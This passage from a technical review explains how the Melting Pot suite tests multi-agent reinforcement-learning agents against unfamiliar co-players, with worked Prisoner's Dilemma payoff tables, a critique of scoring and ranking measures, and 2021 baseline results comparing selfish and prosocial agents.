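Clean Up is complex, so it is often hard to say exactly why a population did badly. Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Repeated is closer to the textbook game. Two players walk around a map and collect green items that stand for cooperation and red items that stand for defection. When one hits the other with a beam, both receive rewards based on what each has collected, using the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

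Each player starts with one item of each colour and plays a mixture of the two moves. A player holding c green and d red items cooperates with weight c / (c + d). If both players have picked up five extra green items, each cooperates with weight 6/7 and earns about 2.84 points. If one of them has picked up five red items instead, it earns about 4.16 points and its partner earns about 0.59. After each interaction, both players go back to one item of each colour. Trained agents usually interact more than 50 times in a game.

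Players cannot see each other's stock of items, but they can see what the other is picking up. A focal agent may therefore notice a defection coming and prepare for it, which is impossible in the textbook game. The end of the game is also uncertain, because after 1,000 steps there is a 10 per cent chance of stopping every 100 steps. Games in the 2021 suite always ended after 1,000 steps, which Leibo and colleagues note made it possible to defect safely near the end.

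The ten scenarios pair a focal agent with one bot each. The bots include unconditional cooperators and defectors, tit for tat, and two kinds of grim reciprocator, one that stops cooperating after a single defection and one that stops after two. Others occasionally defect by mistake, or cooperate for a while and then defect. In SC 8 and SC 9, the bot exploits its partner at first but switches to tit for tat if the partner punishes it.

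The table shows the pattern of scores that each disposition should produce, using the textbook payoffs. It gives a focal player's points over ten rounds, with a simple rule standing in for each disposition. Always cooperate represents naive cooperation, grim trigger represents brittle reciprocity, and always defect represents plain defection. The rule for robust conditional cooperation ignores a single defection. After two in a row, it defects once, then cooperates for two rounds to invite a return to cooperation. If the co-player still defects in the second of these rounds, the rule defects from then on.

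| Co-player | Naive cooperation | Brittle reciprocity | Robust conditional cooperation | Plain defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Always defects | 0 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Grim, after one defection | 30 | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| Grim, after two defections | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| Tit for tat, one mistake in round 3 | 27 | 17 | 27 | 14 |
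| Cooperates for five rounds, then defects | 15 | 19 | 16 | 30 |
| Defects until punished, then tit for tat | 0 | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| Average | 20.3 | 21.8 | 23.5 | 20.0 |

The averages are close together, while the rows differ by as much as 20 points. The weaknesses of naive cooperation and plain defection are easy to see in the rows. Brittle reciprocity is harder to catch, because it matches robust conditional cooperation against four of the eight bots and beats it by three points against two more. It scores ten points lower against each of the other two, where cooperation has to recover after a mistake or a hostile start.

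The last bot in the table also shows why a focal player sometimes has to cooperate before its co-player will. The calculation assumes that this bot, once punished, copies the focal player's previous move. Grim trigger punishes it in round two and then keeps defecting, so the bot keeps defecting too. Tit for tat would also get stuck in mutual defection. Agapiou and colleagues advise cooperating once the bot has shown that it cooperates consistently, but a bot that copies will not do this until the focal player has cooperated first. The robust rule tests whether the bot will cooperate by cooperating for one round, in which it scores 0 when it could have had 1.

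In the first row, the ideal focal agent by that measure would exploit an unconditional cooperator. However, it could identify one only by defecting as a test, which is risky.

Suppose a focal player is equally likely to face an unconditional cooperator, tit for tat, or either kind of grim reciprocator. It earns 30 points by cooperating throughout. It could instead test the bot by defecting in round one and cooperating in round two to see whether the bot retaliates. If the bot doesn't, the focal player defects from round three on. If it does, the focal player cooperates in round three and keeps cooperating only if the bot cooperated in that round. This strategy earns 48 points against the unconditional cooperator, 29 against tit for tat, 20 against the more patient grim reciprocator and 12 against the other. The average is 27.25, so the focal player does better by cooperating throughout.

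That result depends on the mix of strangers. If half were unconditional cooperators and the other three kinds were equally common, testing would earn about 34 points. A focal agent that never tests its partner may therefore be cautious, good-natured or unable to exploit anyone, and the scenario with an unconditional cooperator cannot show which.

### Forgiving mistakes

Brittle reciprocity first shows up with a co-player that plays tit for tat but makes one mistake. The bot below plays tit for tat for ten rounds but defects by accident in round three. The comparison also includes tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row.

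| Focal policy | Focal player's points in rounds 1 to 10 | Focal total | Bot's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 3, 3, 0, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 17 | 17 |
| Tit for tat | 3, 3, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5 | 26 | 26 |
| Tit for two tats | 3, 3, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 27 | 32 |

Grim trigger never returns to cooperation after the mistake, and tit for tat falls into the alternating defections described earlier. Tit for two tats ignores the mistake, so both players return to 3 points a round.

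Over ten rounds, forgiveness gains only one point over tit for tat, partly because the game happens to end on one of the focal player's good rounds. If the same game lasted 50 rounds with no further mistakes, grim trigger would earn 57 points, tit for tat 126 and tit for two tats 147. The bot in SC 6 defects by mistake fairly often, which makes forgiveness even more valuable. When two tit-for-tat players are taking turns defecting, one more mistake at the wrong moment can leave both defecting every round.

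The game Coins tests how an agent deals with a partner that punishes the agent's mistakes. Two players collect coins of two colours, one assigned to each player. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. A "harsh" reciprocator takes only coins of its own colour until the agent takes one of that colour, then takes coins of either colour for 100 steps. A "generous" one tolerates two such mistakes, but retaliates for 150 steps if the agent makes a third within 150 steps of the first.

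A focal agent that tries to cooperate but makes small mistakes will do much better with the generous reciprocator than with the harsh one. Some of the harsh bots go further and spend 50 steps seeking out coins that hurt the focal player, even when this hurts them too. They return to cooperation only if the focal player has stopped taking the wrong coins by then. To restore cooperation, the focal player has to accept losses for a while without retaliating, which is nearly the opposite of what it needs to do with a real exploiter.

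### Pairs of scenarios that change one thing

A single score usually fits more than one explanation. Designers can rule some out by keeping the map and player numbers the same and changing only how the bots behave.

Boat Race has the simplest pairs. Six players race across a river eight times, two to a boat, to reach apples on the far bank. Before each race they have 75 steps to choose partners. In the boat, each player can paddle or flail. If both paddle, the boat moves one place every three steps. If either one flails, the boat has a 10 per cent chance of moving at each step, so moving one place takes about ten steps on average. A player that paddles while its partner flails loses 0.5 points.

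In SC 0 a single focal player joins five bots that always paddle, and it should paddle too. In SC 1 it joins five bots that always flail, and it should flail. An agent that always paddles does well only in SC 0, and one that always flails does relatively well only in SC 1, so an agent has to respond to its partner to do well in both.

Results from this pair are easier to interpret than those from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Flailing beside a willing partner slows the boat for both players, so exploitation does not pay. If an agent flails among paddlers, it has failed to recognise or trust them.

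SC 2 and SC 3 repeat the comparison with five focal players and one bot. In a full race, one focal player has to sit with the bot while the other four row with each other, so the average score across the five will change much less than in the visitor scenarios. SC 4 gives a lone focal player four flailers and one paddler. It can try a new partner in each race until it finds the paddler, since eight races are enough to try all five bots, or it can sit where it can watch the other boats and pick the right partner for the next race. An agent that responds to whoever sits next to it but does not remember who rowed well could do well in SC 0 and SC 1 and still fail SC 4.

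A pair of scenarios in Territory: Inside Out addresses a subtler confusion, between tolerance and inattention. Five players start around the edge of a maze and claim its walls by painting them. The paint dries after 25 steps, and the wall then has a 1 per cent chance at each step of earning its owner a point. Players can paint over each other's walls or fight, and a player hit twice is out for the rest of the game. To do well, neighbours have to settle on borders, though they cannot talk to each other.

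In SC 2, four focal players share the maze with a bot that does nothing. This leaves more land for the four of them, and they might fight over it. If they do not and the score is high, they may have noticed the empty land and divided it peacefully, which would be a real achievement, or they may never have noticed the bot and done what they had always done.

SC 3 helps decide between these explanations. One focal player faces four bots that do nothing, so almost the whole maze is free to claim, and an attentive agent should get a very high score. If a population does well in SC 2 but poorly in SC 3, Agapiou and colleagues conclude that it probably did not respond to the idle bot in SC 2 either. They use the same pair of scenarios in Territory: Rooms, where each player starts in its own room and an empty neighbouring room is an obvious temptation.

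The inference is plausible but not certain. An agent would also get a low score in SC 3 if it noticed the idle bots and left their share of the walls alone, or if it was slow at painting. SC 5 is a useful comparison because it also has one focal player and four bots, but its bots claim moderate territories and mostly tolerate their neighbours. If the agent follows the same routes and claims the same walls in both scenarios, it is ignoring the other players. If it explores the empty areas in SC 3 and then turns back, restraint is more likely. Researchers have to watch the games to see this difference, because the final scores may be identical.

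The distinction matters when an agent meets the aggressive bots in SC 0 and SC 1 of the same game. An agent that seems tolerant because it never looks at its neighbours is unlikely to notice when one of them invades.

### What the designers did not think of

All these tests include only the kinds of strangers their designers have imagined. Real newcomers may behave differently, so a population could pass every scenario and still have a serious weakness.

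A bot that defects in every odd round and cooperates in every even round can exploit the robust rule in the earlier table. The bot never defects twice in a row, so the rule never retaliates. Over ten rounds the focal player earns 15 points, the same as an unconditional cooperator would, and the bot earns 40. Against the same bot, tit for tat would earn 25 points and grim trigger 29, so the most forgiving of the three policies does worst. None of the ten scenarios in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has a bot like this, so a population trained towards forgiveness could do well in all ten and still be easily exploited by a very simple bot.

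Designers choose a bot's rewards and partners but do not write out everything it does. In Commons Harvest: Open, a game about sharing patches of apples, two of the bots trained among others that were rewarded for firing their beams. These two became quick to fire at anyone nearby and good at avoiding being hit, and the focal players have to cope with both habits. Learned bots therefore do some things their designers did not expect, though mostly within the kind of behaviour the designers had in mind.

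Designers can also build partners that test for abilities no current agent has, as long as they can think of the social problem to test. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, two players have to guard the two entrances to a room full of apples, and each has to rely on the other to guard its door and not to overharvest. Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier work that agents rarely learn this, so they penalised bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot learned to stay on its own side, defend its own door and look after its own apples. To a focal agent, such a bot is a reliable partner, even though it has no general grasp of trust.

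Keeping the bots secret makes it harder to tune an agent to particular opponents. In the contest that Trivedi and colleagues describe, entrants could study 22 public scenarios, including the bots' code, but the final ranking used 51 others whose bots they could not inspect. Secrecy does little to widen the range of behaviour, since the organisers built the hidden bots by the same methods and deliberately kept the hidden scenarios similar to the public ones.

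The most promising reply is that anyone can add scenarios, and Leibo and colleagues expect new background populations to use the latest trained agents. An exploiter that defects on alternate rounds would be easy to add now that someone has thought of it. Adding agents that other groups trained for their own purposes would bring in habits that no test designer chose, as the entrants to Axelrod's tournaments did. But independently trained agents often develop similar habits, such as mutual defection, so designers would still need to supply the rarer kinds of co-player, including those that forgive, take turns or stop exploiting others when punished at the right time.

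## How results are scored, and what the score can hide

The main score in a Melting Pot test is the focal return, the average reward per player earned by the agents under test. For a game M with N players, Leibo and colleagues define it as

R̄(f | M, c, g) = (1/m) Σ cᵢ · E[Rᵢ(π | M)],

summed over all players i from 1 to N. As before, f is the focal population and g the background population. The configuration vector c = (c₁, …, c_N) marks who is focal: cᵢ is 1 if player i is under test and 0 if it is a bot, and m is the number of ones. The list of policies drawn for the players is π, Rᵢ(π | M) is player i's return with those policies, and E averages over the draws.

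Suppose four focal players share Clean Up with three free riders, so that c = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and m = 4. If the focal players eat 30, 40, 40 and 50 apples, the focal return is 40. If each free rider eats 100, those 300 apples don't count toward the score, though they leave fewer apples for the focal players.

Agapiou and colleagues rejected total welfare, the sum of everyone's rewards including the bots', as the main score, although it is a more obvious measure of cooperation. The suite also contains zero-sum games, where the total is always zero, so an agent that won every round of rock-paper-scissors would get the same total as one that lost every round. The focal return works in every game in the suite, but in mixed-motive games it leaves out the bots' rewards.

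### Mutual gain and exploitation can earn the same score

Pavlov, the rule that cooperates after both players make the same move, shows how much this omission matters. A focal player that always cooperates with a Pavlov bot for ten rounds earns 30 points, and so does the bot. A focal player that always defects earns 5 points in each odd round, when Pavlov cooperates, and 1 in each even round. Its total is also 30, but the bot gets only 5, so the focal return doesn't distinguish cooperation from exploitation here.

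If the co-player always cooperates, a focal agent that always defects earns 50 points and one that cooperates earns 30, so scoring by focal return ranks the exploiter higher. Scoring by total welfare would reverse the order, because the two players together earn 50 points when the focal agent defects and 60 when it cooperates.

Leibo and colleagues therefore propose secondary measures. The simplest is the background return, the bots' average reward:

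(1 / (N − m)) Σ (1 − cᵢ) · E[Rᵢ(π | M)].

In the Pavlov example, it is 30 with the cooperator and 5 with the defector. The researchers suggest that harm to the bots may indicate how the agents would affect people.

A high background return can mean that the bots are exploiting the focal players. A focal player that always cooperates with a defector, for example, gives it 50 points over ten rounds and gets nothing. A low background return may result from the bots' own behavior, as when free riders meet focal players who also refuse to clean. The focal and background returns therefore have to be read together, and the background return should preferably be compared with what the same bots earn when other agents are the focal players.

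The second measure is equality among the background players. It equals one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

Q = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ⁺ − rⱼ⁺|) / (2n Σᵢ rᵢ⁺),

where n is the number of bots, both i and j run over all of them, and rᵢ⁺ is bot i's return, or zero if that return is negative. Four bots with equal positive returns give Q = 1. If two of them earn 60 points and two earn 20, the differences add up to 320, the denominator is 1,280, and Q is 0.75. Leibo and colleagues describe Q as 0 when only one bot has a positive return, but their formula gives 1/n, or 0.25 with four bots. Because it treats every loss as zero, Q also cannot distinguish a bot that earned nothing from one that lost heavily.

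Leibo and colleagues applied both measures to scenarios where the bots were at least half of the players, leaving out zero-sum games. On average, bots earned more with prosocial agents than with agents trained on their own rewards. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task well enough to be useful partners. Prosocial agents usually did not make the bots' returns less equal. In Chicken in the Matrix, a game where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, they greatly raised the bots' average return but made returns slightly less equal. The researchers think equality fell because only some bots found a prosocial player to exploit.

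Neither measure reflects inequality within the focal group. In Commons Harvest: Closed, where a player can keep everyone else out of a room full of apples, five focal players who eat 100, 100, 0, 0 and 0 apples have the same focal return as five who eat 40 each. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that their score would not reward agents for learning to take turns in the rooms.

Some recent work reports several measures instead of a single main score. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which simulates groups of language-model agents sharing a resource, reports how long the resource lasts, the total payoff, how equally the agents share it and how much a dominant agent takes. A reader can then see whether a high total came from restraint by everyone or from one agent taking most of the resource.

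### Putting different games on one scale

Raw returns are hard to compare across games. Forty apples may be a poor result in one scenario and an excellent one in another. Melting Pot therefore converts each focal return x into a performance score,

s = (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min),

where x_min and x_max are the lowest and highest returns that any of the compared agents earned in that scenario. The comparison includes two agents meant to mark the ends of the scale. One moves at random. The other is the exploiter baseline, which the researchers train directly on the test scenario for up to a billion steps, rewarding each agent for its own return.

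In the 2021 suite's eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one focal player joins seven unconditional cooperators. The random agent earned 1.9 points and the exploiter 55.7. A standard reinforcement-learning agent called A3C earned 30.9, so its score is (30.9 − 1.9) / (55.7 − 1.9), or about 0.54.

The scale stops working when either of these agents behaves unexpectedly. In Coins, the random agent scores much too low. If both players take coins of either colour, each ends up near zero because their gains and losses roughly cancel. But a random agent picks up few coins and provokes the reciprocating bots by taking the wrong ones, so its return is a large negative number.

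The following figures are invented to show the effect. Suppose the random agent earns −120, an agent that never cooperates earns 0, and the exploiter earns 40 by cooperating. The agent that never cooperates gets a score of

(0 + 120) / (40 + 120) = 0.75.

If the random agent had earned −10, the same behaviour would score 10/50, or 0.20. Agapiou and colleagues watched the games and found that none of their agents had learned to cooperate in Coins, although the normalized scores looked strong.

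The exploiter is meant to set the top of the scale, but it is sometimes too weak to do so. Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios where it did no better than the random agent. In five of them, all in a repeated version of rock-paper-scissors, a different learning algorithm produced a much stronger exploiter. In the rest, the top of the scale is the best result that any tested agent got, which makes the agents' scores look too high.

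In Clean Up SC 1, three free riders join four focal players. The exploiter is trained directly on this scenario to give an upper bound for the scores, but this training does not remove the dilemma among the four focal players. Each is still rewarded only for the apples it eats and would rather leave the cleaning to the other three. In the 2021 results, the exploiter ate no apples. The best agents in the scenario, a prosocial version of an algorithm called V-MPO, ate 28.4 each and so received the top score of 1, though they had eaten 188.6 each in training. Leibo and colleagues suggest that an exploiter trained on its group's shared reward might give a better upper bound.

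Exploiters can also fail because the bots are too strong to learn from. In one scenario of King of the Hill, a game in which two teams fight over a central area, the exploiter lost by about 990 points, the same margin as the random agent. V-MPO agents lost by only 3, although they had never met these bots. They had trained in self-play, against opponents that started out as weak as they were and improved at about the same pace.

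Random agents can also outscore trained ones. In a cooking scenario with skilled bots, Agapiou and colleagues found that the random agent scored highest. It stayed out of the way while the trained agents interfered with the cooks. Such a score may have little to do with the focal players. In the 2021 results for a kitchen divided by a counter, no agent earned anything in self-play, but when bots took some of the places, random agents earned 198.6 points each and V-MPO agents earned 125.0. Those points must have come mainly from the bots' work.

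*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed entries to the Melting Pot contest on a fixed scale based on the range of the 2022 baselines. An entry scored above 1 if it beat the best baseline and below 0 if it did worse than the worst. A team's score on this scale doesn't depend on who else entered, but any fault in the original baselines still affects it.

### The mix of bots decides the winner

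Even if scores are perfectly scaled, the mix of co-players affects a test average, just as it affects training against varied opponents. Suppose a test of the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma has one unconditional cooperator, one defector and one tit-for-tat player. If each co-player counts equally, adding a second tit-for-tat player raises that strategy's weight in the average from a third to a half.

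| Focal policy | Mean with one tit for tat | Mean with two |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | 22.5 |
| Tit for tat | 23 | 24.75 |
| Always defect | 24.7 | 22 |

Always defect ranks first in one test and last in the other, even though the policies are the same and the second test contains no new kind of co-player. A mean score should therefore be reported with the mix of bots used, and a claim that one training method is better than another should hold for other reasonable mixes.

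Averaging over a whole suite raises the same difficulty. If every scenario has equal weight, Clean Up, which has nine scenarios in the 2022 version, counts almost twice as much as Boat Race, which has five. Averaging within each game first fixes this, but then cooking counts seven times as much as Clean Up, because the suite has seven cooking games. An agent that is bad at cooking would lose points in all seven for what may be one weakness.

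Leibo and colleagues warn that ranking the algorithms is complicated and that they made only a simple comparison. In 2021 V-MPO had the highest average, followed by OPRE, an algorithm designed for games with several players, and then A3C. In 2022 a revised A3C came first and OPRE last. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason for the change was that A3C gained a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had. They also added many scenarios and changed the computing set-up, so the reversal is weak evidence of which algorithm copes best with strangers.

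*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of repeated entries with a clone-invariant rating, meaning that adding a copy of an existing strategy leaves every rating unchanged. A plain average is not clone-invariant, as the example of the second tit-for-tat bot shows. Earlier clone-invariant ratings worked only for two-player zero-sum games, and this is the first that works for any number of players with partly shared interests.

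Their method looks for a joint pattern of play from which no player would gain by committing to one fixed strategy instead. Game theorists call this a coarse correlated equilibrium. Among all such patterns, the method selects the one where deviating costs the most. A strategy's rating is the change in payoff that a player would expect from switching to it, so the best possible rating is zero:

r(a′) = Σ σ*(a) · [G(a′, a₋) − G(a)].

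Here, a is a combination of everyone's strategies, σ*(a) is its probability in the chosen equilibrium, G is the player's payoff, and G(a′, a₋) is that payoff if the player switches to a′ while the others keep their strategies.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. Defecting gets a rating of 0 and cooperating gets −1, because a player who switched to cooperating would earn 0 points instead of 1. The method deals with duplicates, but it still rates a strategy by what it earns for the player who uses it. Like the focal return, it therefore doesn't account for whether the strategy exploits co-players.

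Ignoring copies can also be wrong. If a test contains two tit-for-tat bots because such players are twice as common among the strangers an agent will meet, the repetition is useful information. Clone invariance helps most when the number of copies reflects only what was easy to build.

### Elo ratings and results that go in circles

Researchers often turn to Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each player i has a rating θᵢ, and its predicted probability of beating player j is

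1 / (1 + 10^((θⱼ − θᵢ)/400)).

An agent with a lead of 400 Elo points is predicted to win about 91 per cent of the time. Marris and colleagues point out that Elo is defined only for two-player zero-sum games in which both sides have the same options. Researchers can use it for other games by counting the higher score in the same scenario as a win. Leibo and colleagues reported Elo separately for their competitive games and for all the others.

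A single rating per agent works only if results are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Results among just five of the bots from the earlier table of dispositions are not transitive. The numbers are the focal player's points over ten rounds.

| Co-player | Brittle reciprocity | Robust conditional cooperation | Plain defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 9 | 6 | 10 |
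| Cooperates for five rounds, then defects | 19 | 16 | 30 |
| Defects until punished, then tit for tat | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| Grim, after one defection | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| Grim, after two defections | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Average | 19.4 | 20.2 | 16.4 |

Plain defection outscores brittle reciprocity with three of the five bots. Brittle reciprocity outscores robust conditional cooperation with two, loses with one and ties with the other two. Robust conditional cooperation outscores plain defection with three. If a tie counts as half a win, each of these comparisons comes out 3 to 2, so the three policies form a cycle. The Elo ratings that best fit these results are equal, which predicts an even contest between any two of the policies.

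Counting wins also ignores their size. Robust conditional cooperation has the highest average because it beats brittle reciprocity once, by 10 points, and loses to it twice, by 3 points each time. Marris and colleagues name this disregard for size as the main disadvantage of voting-based methods, which treat each scenario's ranking of the agents as a vote.

Game theory can score policies that beat each other in a circle without ranking them. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes a common version, in which two evaluators each choose an agent and the one whose agent is preferred wins. At equilibrium, they choose at random with certain probabilities, and every agent with a positive probability counts as a winner. In the example above, each of the three policies would get a probability of one third. This describes the results fairly but gives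 little help to someone who has to choose one policy.

*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) ranks whole combinations of policies for long games where players' interests partly align. This suits games where a policy's value depends on the other players' policies, but an agent playing with strangers can choose only its own policy.

It is less clear how much circular results matter in practice. In *Game Arena* (2026), eight language models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which a hidden minority tries to deceive the other players. The full results contained no circles, and Elo, voting methods and a game-theoretic ranking all produced the same order. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two circles on average, so many apparent circles in small tests are probably noise. This may not hold for cooperative games, because Werewolf has winners and losers,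 while the circle in the table came from policies that do well with different kinds of partner.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares ranking methods by how quickly they approach a known correct order. In each round, a method received two agents' scores on one task and updated its ranking. Elo was consistently reliable despite its theoretical faults. A newer method, which searches for the ranking that disagrees least with the individual results, did about as well on artificial data and significantly better on data from agents playing Atari games. The experiment shows how to recover a ranking from little data, but because those agents had no co-players, it doesn't show whether a high rank means good conduct towards strangers. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that Elo often predicts the better of two players well from few games, but can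 rank the whole field in the wrong order even when the true results are transitive.

### Worst cases

An average can hide one disastrous encounter behind several good ones. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, report two further measures alongside the mean focal return. Worst-case utility is the lowest focal return in any scenario. Worst-case regret is based on how much the policy π could have improved in each scenario σ:

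regret(π, σ) = U*(σ) − U(π, σ),

where U is its focal return and U* the highest return that any policy could earn there. The measure is the largest regret across all scenarios. They recommend worst-case utility when a result below some threshold is unacceptable, as in surgery, and regret when the aim is to avoid falling far short of what was possible.

Both measures give odd results in mixed-motive games. The next table uses the earlier test with one unconditional cooperator, one defector and one tit-for-tat player. Over ten rounds, a policy can earn at most 50 points against the cooperator, 10 against the defector and 32 against the tit-for-tat player, the last by cooperating until the final round and then defecting.

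| Focal policy | Lowest return | Largest regret | Largest regret without the unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Tit for tat | 9 | 20 | 2 |
| Always defect | 10 | 18 | 18 |

An agent's lowest return depends entirely on its game with the defector, in which no agent can earn more than 10 points. This score exposes naive cooperation, but it ranks always defect first and ignores the fact that always defect earns 16 fewer points than tit for tat when paired with a reciprocator.

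Regret corrects for some bots being harder than others. It also counts every missed chance to exploit an unconditional cooperator as a loss, so tit for tat has a regret of 20 for cooperating with one. If that bot is excluded, tit for tat has by far the smallest regret. Villin and colleagues designed the measures for teams with partly shared goals, where the best response to a helpful partner is usually to help. Before using them in a mixed-motive test, researchers would have to decide whether exploiting a cooperator should count as success.

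An algorithm that searches without restriction for the worst-case partner may produce teammates that do badly with anybody. *ROTATE* (2025), a training method for cooperating with unfamiliar partners, therefore restricts its search to competent teammates.

Tešić and colleagues try to replace the single ranking with a profile of abilities. They label each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it demands, then use a statistical model to infer the strength of each ability from an agent's scores. This matters because a result of 30 per cent on one group of tasks and 80 per cent on another may only mean that the second group was easier. They found that some lower-scoring contest entries had stronger cooperative abilities, while the top entries tended to do well in scenarios that demanded no cooperation. The profiles depend on people labelling the demands correctly, and the researchers recommend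 better labels that overlap less.

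## What the tests found for agents trained by self-play and by shared reward

The 2021 and 2022 Melting Pot baseline studies both found that agents trained on the group's average reward usually scored worse among strangers than agents trained on their own reward. Both also found games where the agents trained on group reward did better, but the studies got opposite results in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt.

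### The 2021 baselines

Leibo and colleagues trained agents on 21 substrates with three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, and tested them in about 85 scenarios. V-MPO was then among the best algorithms for single-player tasks. OPRE chooses among 16 learned options, and part of its network receives the co-players' observations during training. Each algorithm had a selfish version, in which agents learned from their own reward, and a prosocial version, in which they learned from the group's average reward. The prosocial version was not used in zero-sum games because the average there is always zero.

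For a game with N players, the researchers trained N agents together, each with its own network, for a billion steps per agent. They did this only once for each algorithm and game, so a single surprising score may be due to chance.

The table shows points per focal player for the two versions of OPRE. In Stag Hunt, two players who hunt stag get 4 points each, but a stag hunter whose partner hunts hare gets 0. A hare hunter always gets 2. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players score only if they make the same choice, and then the player whose favourite it is gets 3 points and the other gets 2. In Commons Harvest: Open, 16 players share patches of apples that regrow more slowly as they empty, and not at all once the last apple is gone.

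| Game | Co-players | Selfish OPRE | Prosocial OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Training partners | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| | Seven hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| | Seven stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Training partners | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| | Strangers who choose Bach | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| | Strangers who choose Stravinsky | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Training partners | 7.1 | 22.8 |
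| | Five other focal players and two defectors | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| | Seven unconditional cooperators | 28.2 | 5.5 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | Training partners | 16.2 | 64.0 |
| | 13 other focal players and two greedy bots | 16.1 | 23.7 |
| | Nine other focal players and six greedy bots | 16.7 | 10.4 |

Leibo and colleagues single out Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, where the prosocial versions of OPRE and A3C did about as well as the selfish versions, or better, in training. Among strangers, however, they scored much closer to the random agent. The researchers attribute this to naive cooperation, meaning that the agents had learned only cooperative strategies, so defectors could exploit them.

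The best evidence comes from the tests with hare hunters. An agent that keeps hunting stag beside them earns nothing, and prosocial OPRE scored 2.4 points, barely more than the random agent's 1.3. Training on the averaged reward does not explain this low score. A stag hunter and a hare hunter earn 2 points between them, while two hare hunters earn 4, so an agent maximising the group's total reward should also have switched to hare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the averaged reward favours cooperating even with a known defector.

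Naive cooperation explains the results in Bach or Stravinsky less well, because the game has no defectors in the usual sense. Players who make different choices both get nothing. The prosocial agents' trouble looks more like the mismatched conventions in Hanabi, and the selfish agents had it too. Selfish OPRE scored 8.9 among strangers who chose Bach but only 1.3 among those who chose Stravinsky, probably because it had settled on Bach in training.

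### Clean Up, and who does the cleaning

In Clean Up, prosocial agents did better than selfish ones. By the end of training, all three kinds of selfish agent were eating no apples because nobody cleaned the river. The prosocial agents ate 37 apples each with A3C, 73 with OPRE and 189 with V-MPO. Leibo and colleagues conclude that only the prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than random.

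Their raw scores support this when the focal players have to do the cleaning. When bots do it, selfish agents can eat many apples. With four altruistic bots cleaning the river, selfish OPRE ate 331 apples per player and prosocial OPRE ate 291. With two suspicious reciprocators, selfish OPRE ate 134, prosocial OPRE 151 and the random agent 42.

### How selfish agents gain from helpful strangers

The selfish agents often scored far more among strangers than they had in training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish OPRE agents scored 7.1 in training, probably because they mostly defected against one another. When one of them joined seven unconditional cooperators, it earned 28.2. In Allelopathic Harvest, where 16 players can plant berries or eat them, selfish OPRE agents earned 61 points each in training and 140 when four of them joined twelve bots that planted diligently. The prosocial agents'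 score fell from 92 to 39.

Defectors account for little of the gap between prosocial and selfish OPRE in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When two defectors joined six focal players, prosocial OPRE's score fell from 22.8 to 6.6, as one would expect of naive cooperators, but selfish OPRE scored only 7.3 in the same scenario. The large gaps are in scenarios where the bots start by cooperating.

In the scenarios with grim reciprocators, the designers expected steady cooperation to work best until near the end of the game. But against seven bots that each forgave one defection, selfish OPRE earned 46.8 points and prosocial OPRE 7.5. Defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points in the 2021 version of the game, so a visitor could earn up to 56 points by defecting twice against each bot before all of them retaliated. If the bots forgave nothing, the visitor could defect once against each, for 28 points.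 Selfish OPRE earned 30.5 in that scenario. These estimates are generous, because the bots also triggered retaliation in one another, but they show how exploiting a group of grim reciprocators can be worthwhile even when exploiting a single one is not.

Focal return, the score in these tests, also differs from what prosocial agents learn to maximise. They train to raise the average reward of all players, which would include the bots when they play with strangers. The bots did usually earn more when playing with prosocial agents. Even a prosocial agent that generalised perfectly would therefore pass up the extra point it could get by defecting against a cooperator.

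However, one point per encounter is too little to explain a gap of 28.2 to 5.5. Naive cooperation does not explain it either, because an agent that always cooperates should do about as well among seven cooperative strangers as among its cooperative training partners. The Stag Hunt result is similarly puzzling, because hunting stag is the right choice among stag hunters, yet prosocial OPRE earned 16.4 points there, down from 41.6 in training.

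A rule of the 2021 games may be responsible. After each encounter, the player with the lower reward lost its items and left the game for 200 of its 1,000 steps. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the winner stayed and kept its items for the next encounter. If the rewards were equal, the player who had fired the beam stayed. Suppose one player holds six green items and its partner holds five green and one red. The first earns 2.5 points and the second about 3.2, so the more cooperative player leaves.

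A selfish agent has a strong incentive to avoid losing these encounters, but a prosocial agent has much less reason to care which of the two leaves, since the group's average counts both equally. Among strangers, a prosocial agent may therefore spend much of the game waiting to return. Prosocial OPRE scored 5.5 points, less than it would get from two fully cooperative encounters. Leibo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and there may be others. Agapiou and colleagues point out that in the 2022 version, green items run short when seven cooperators are all collecting them.

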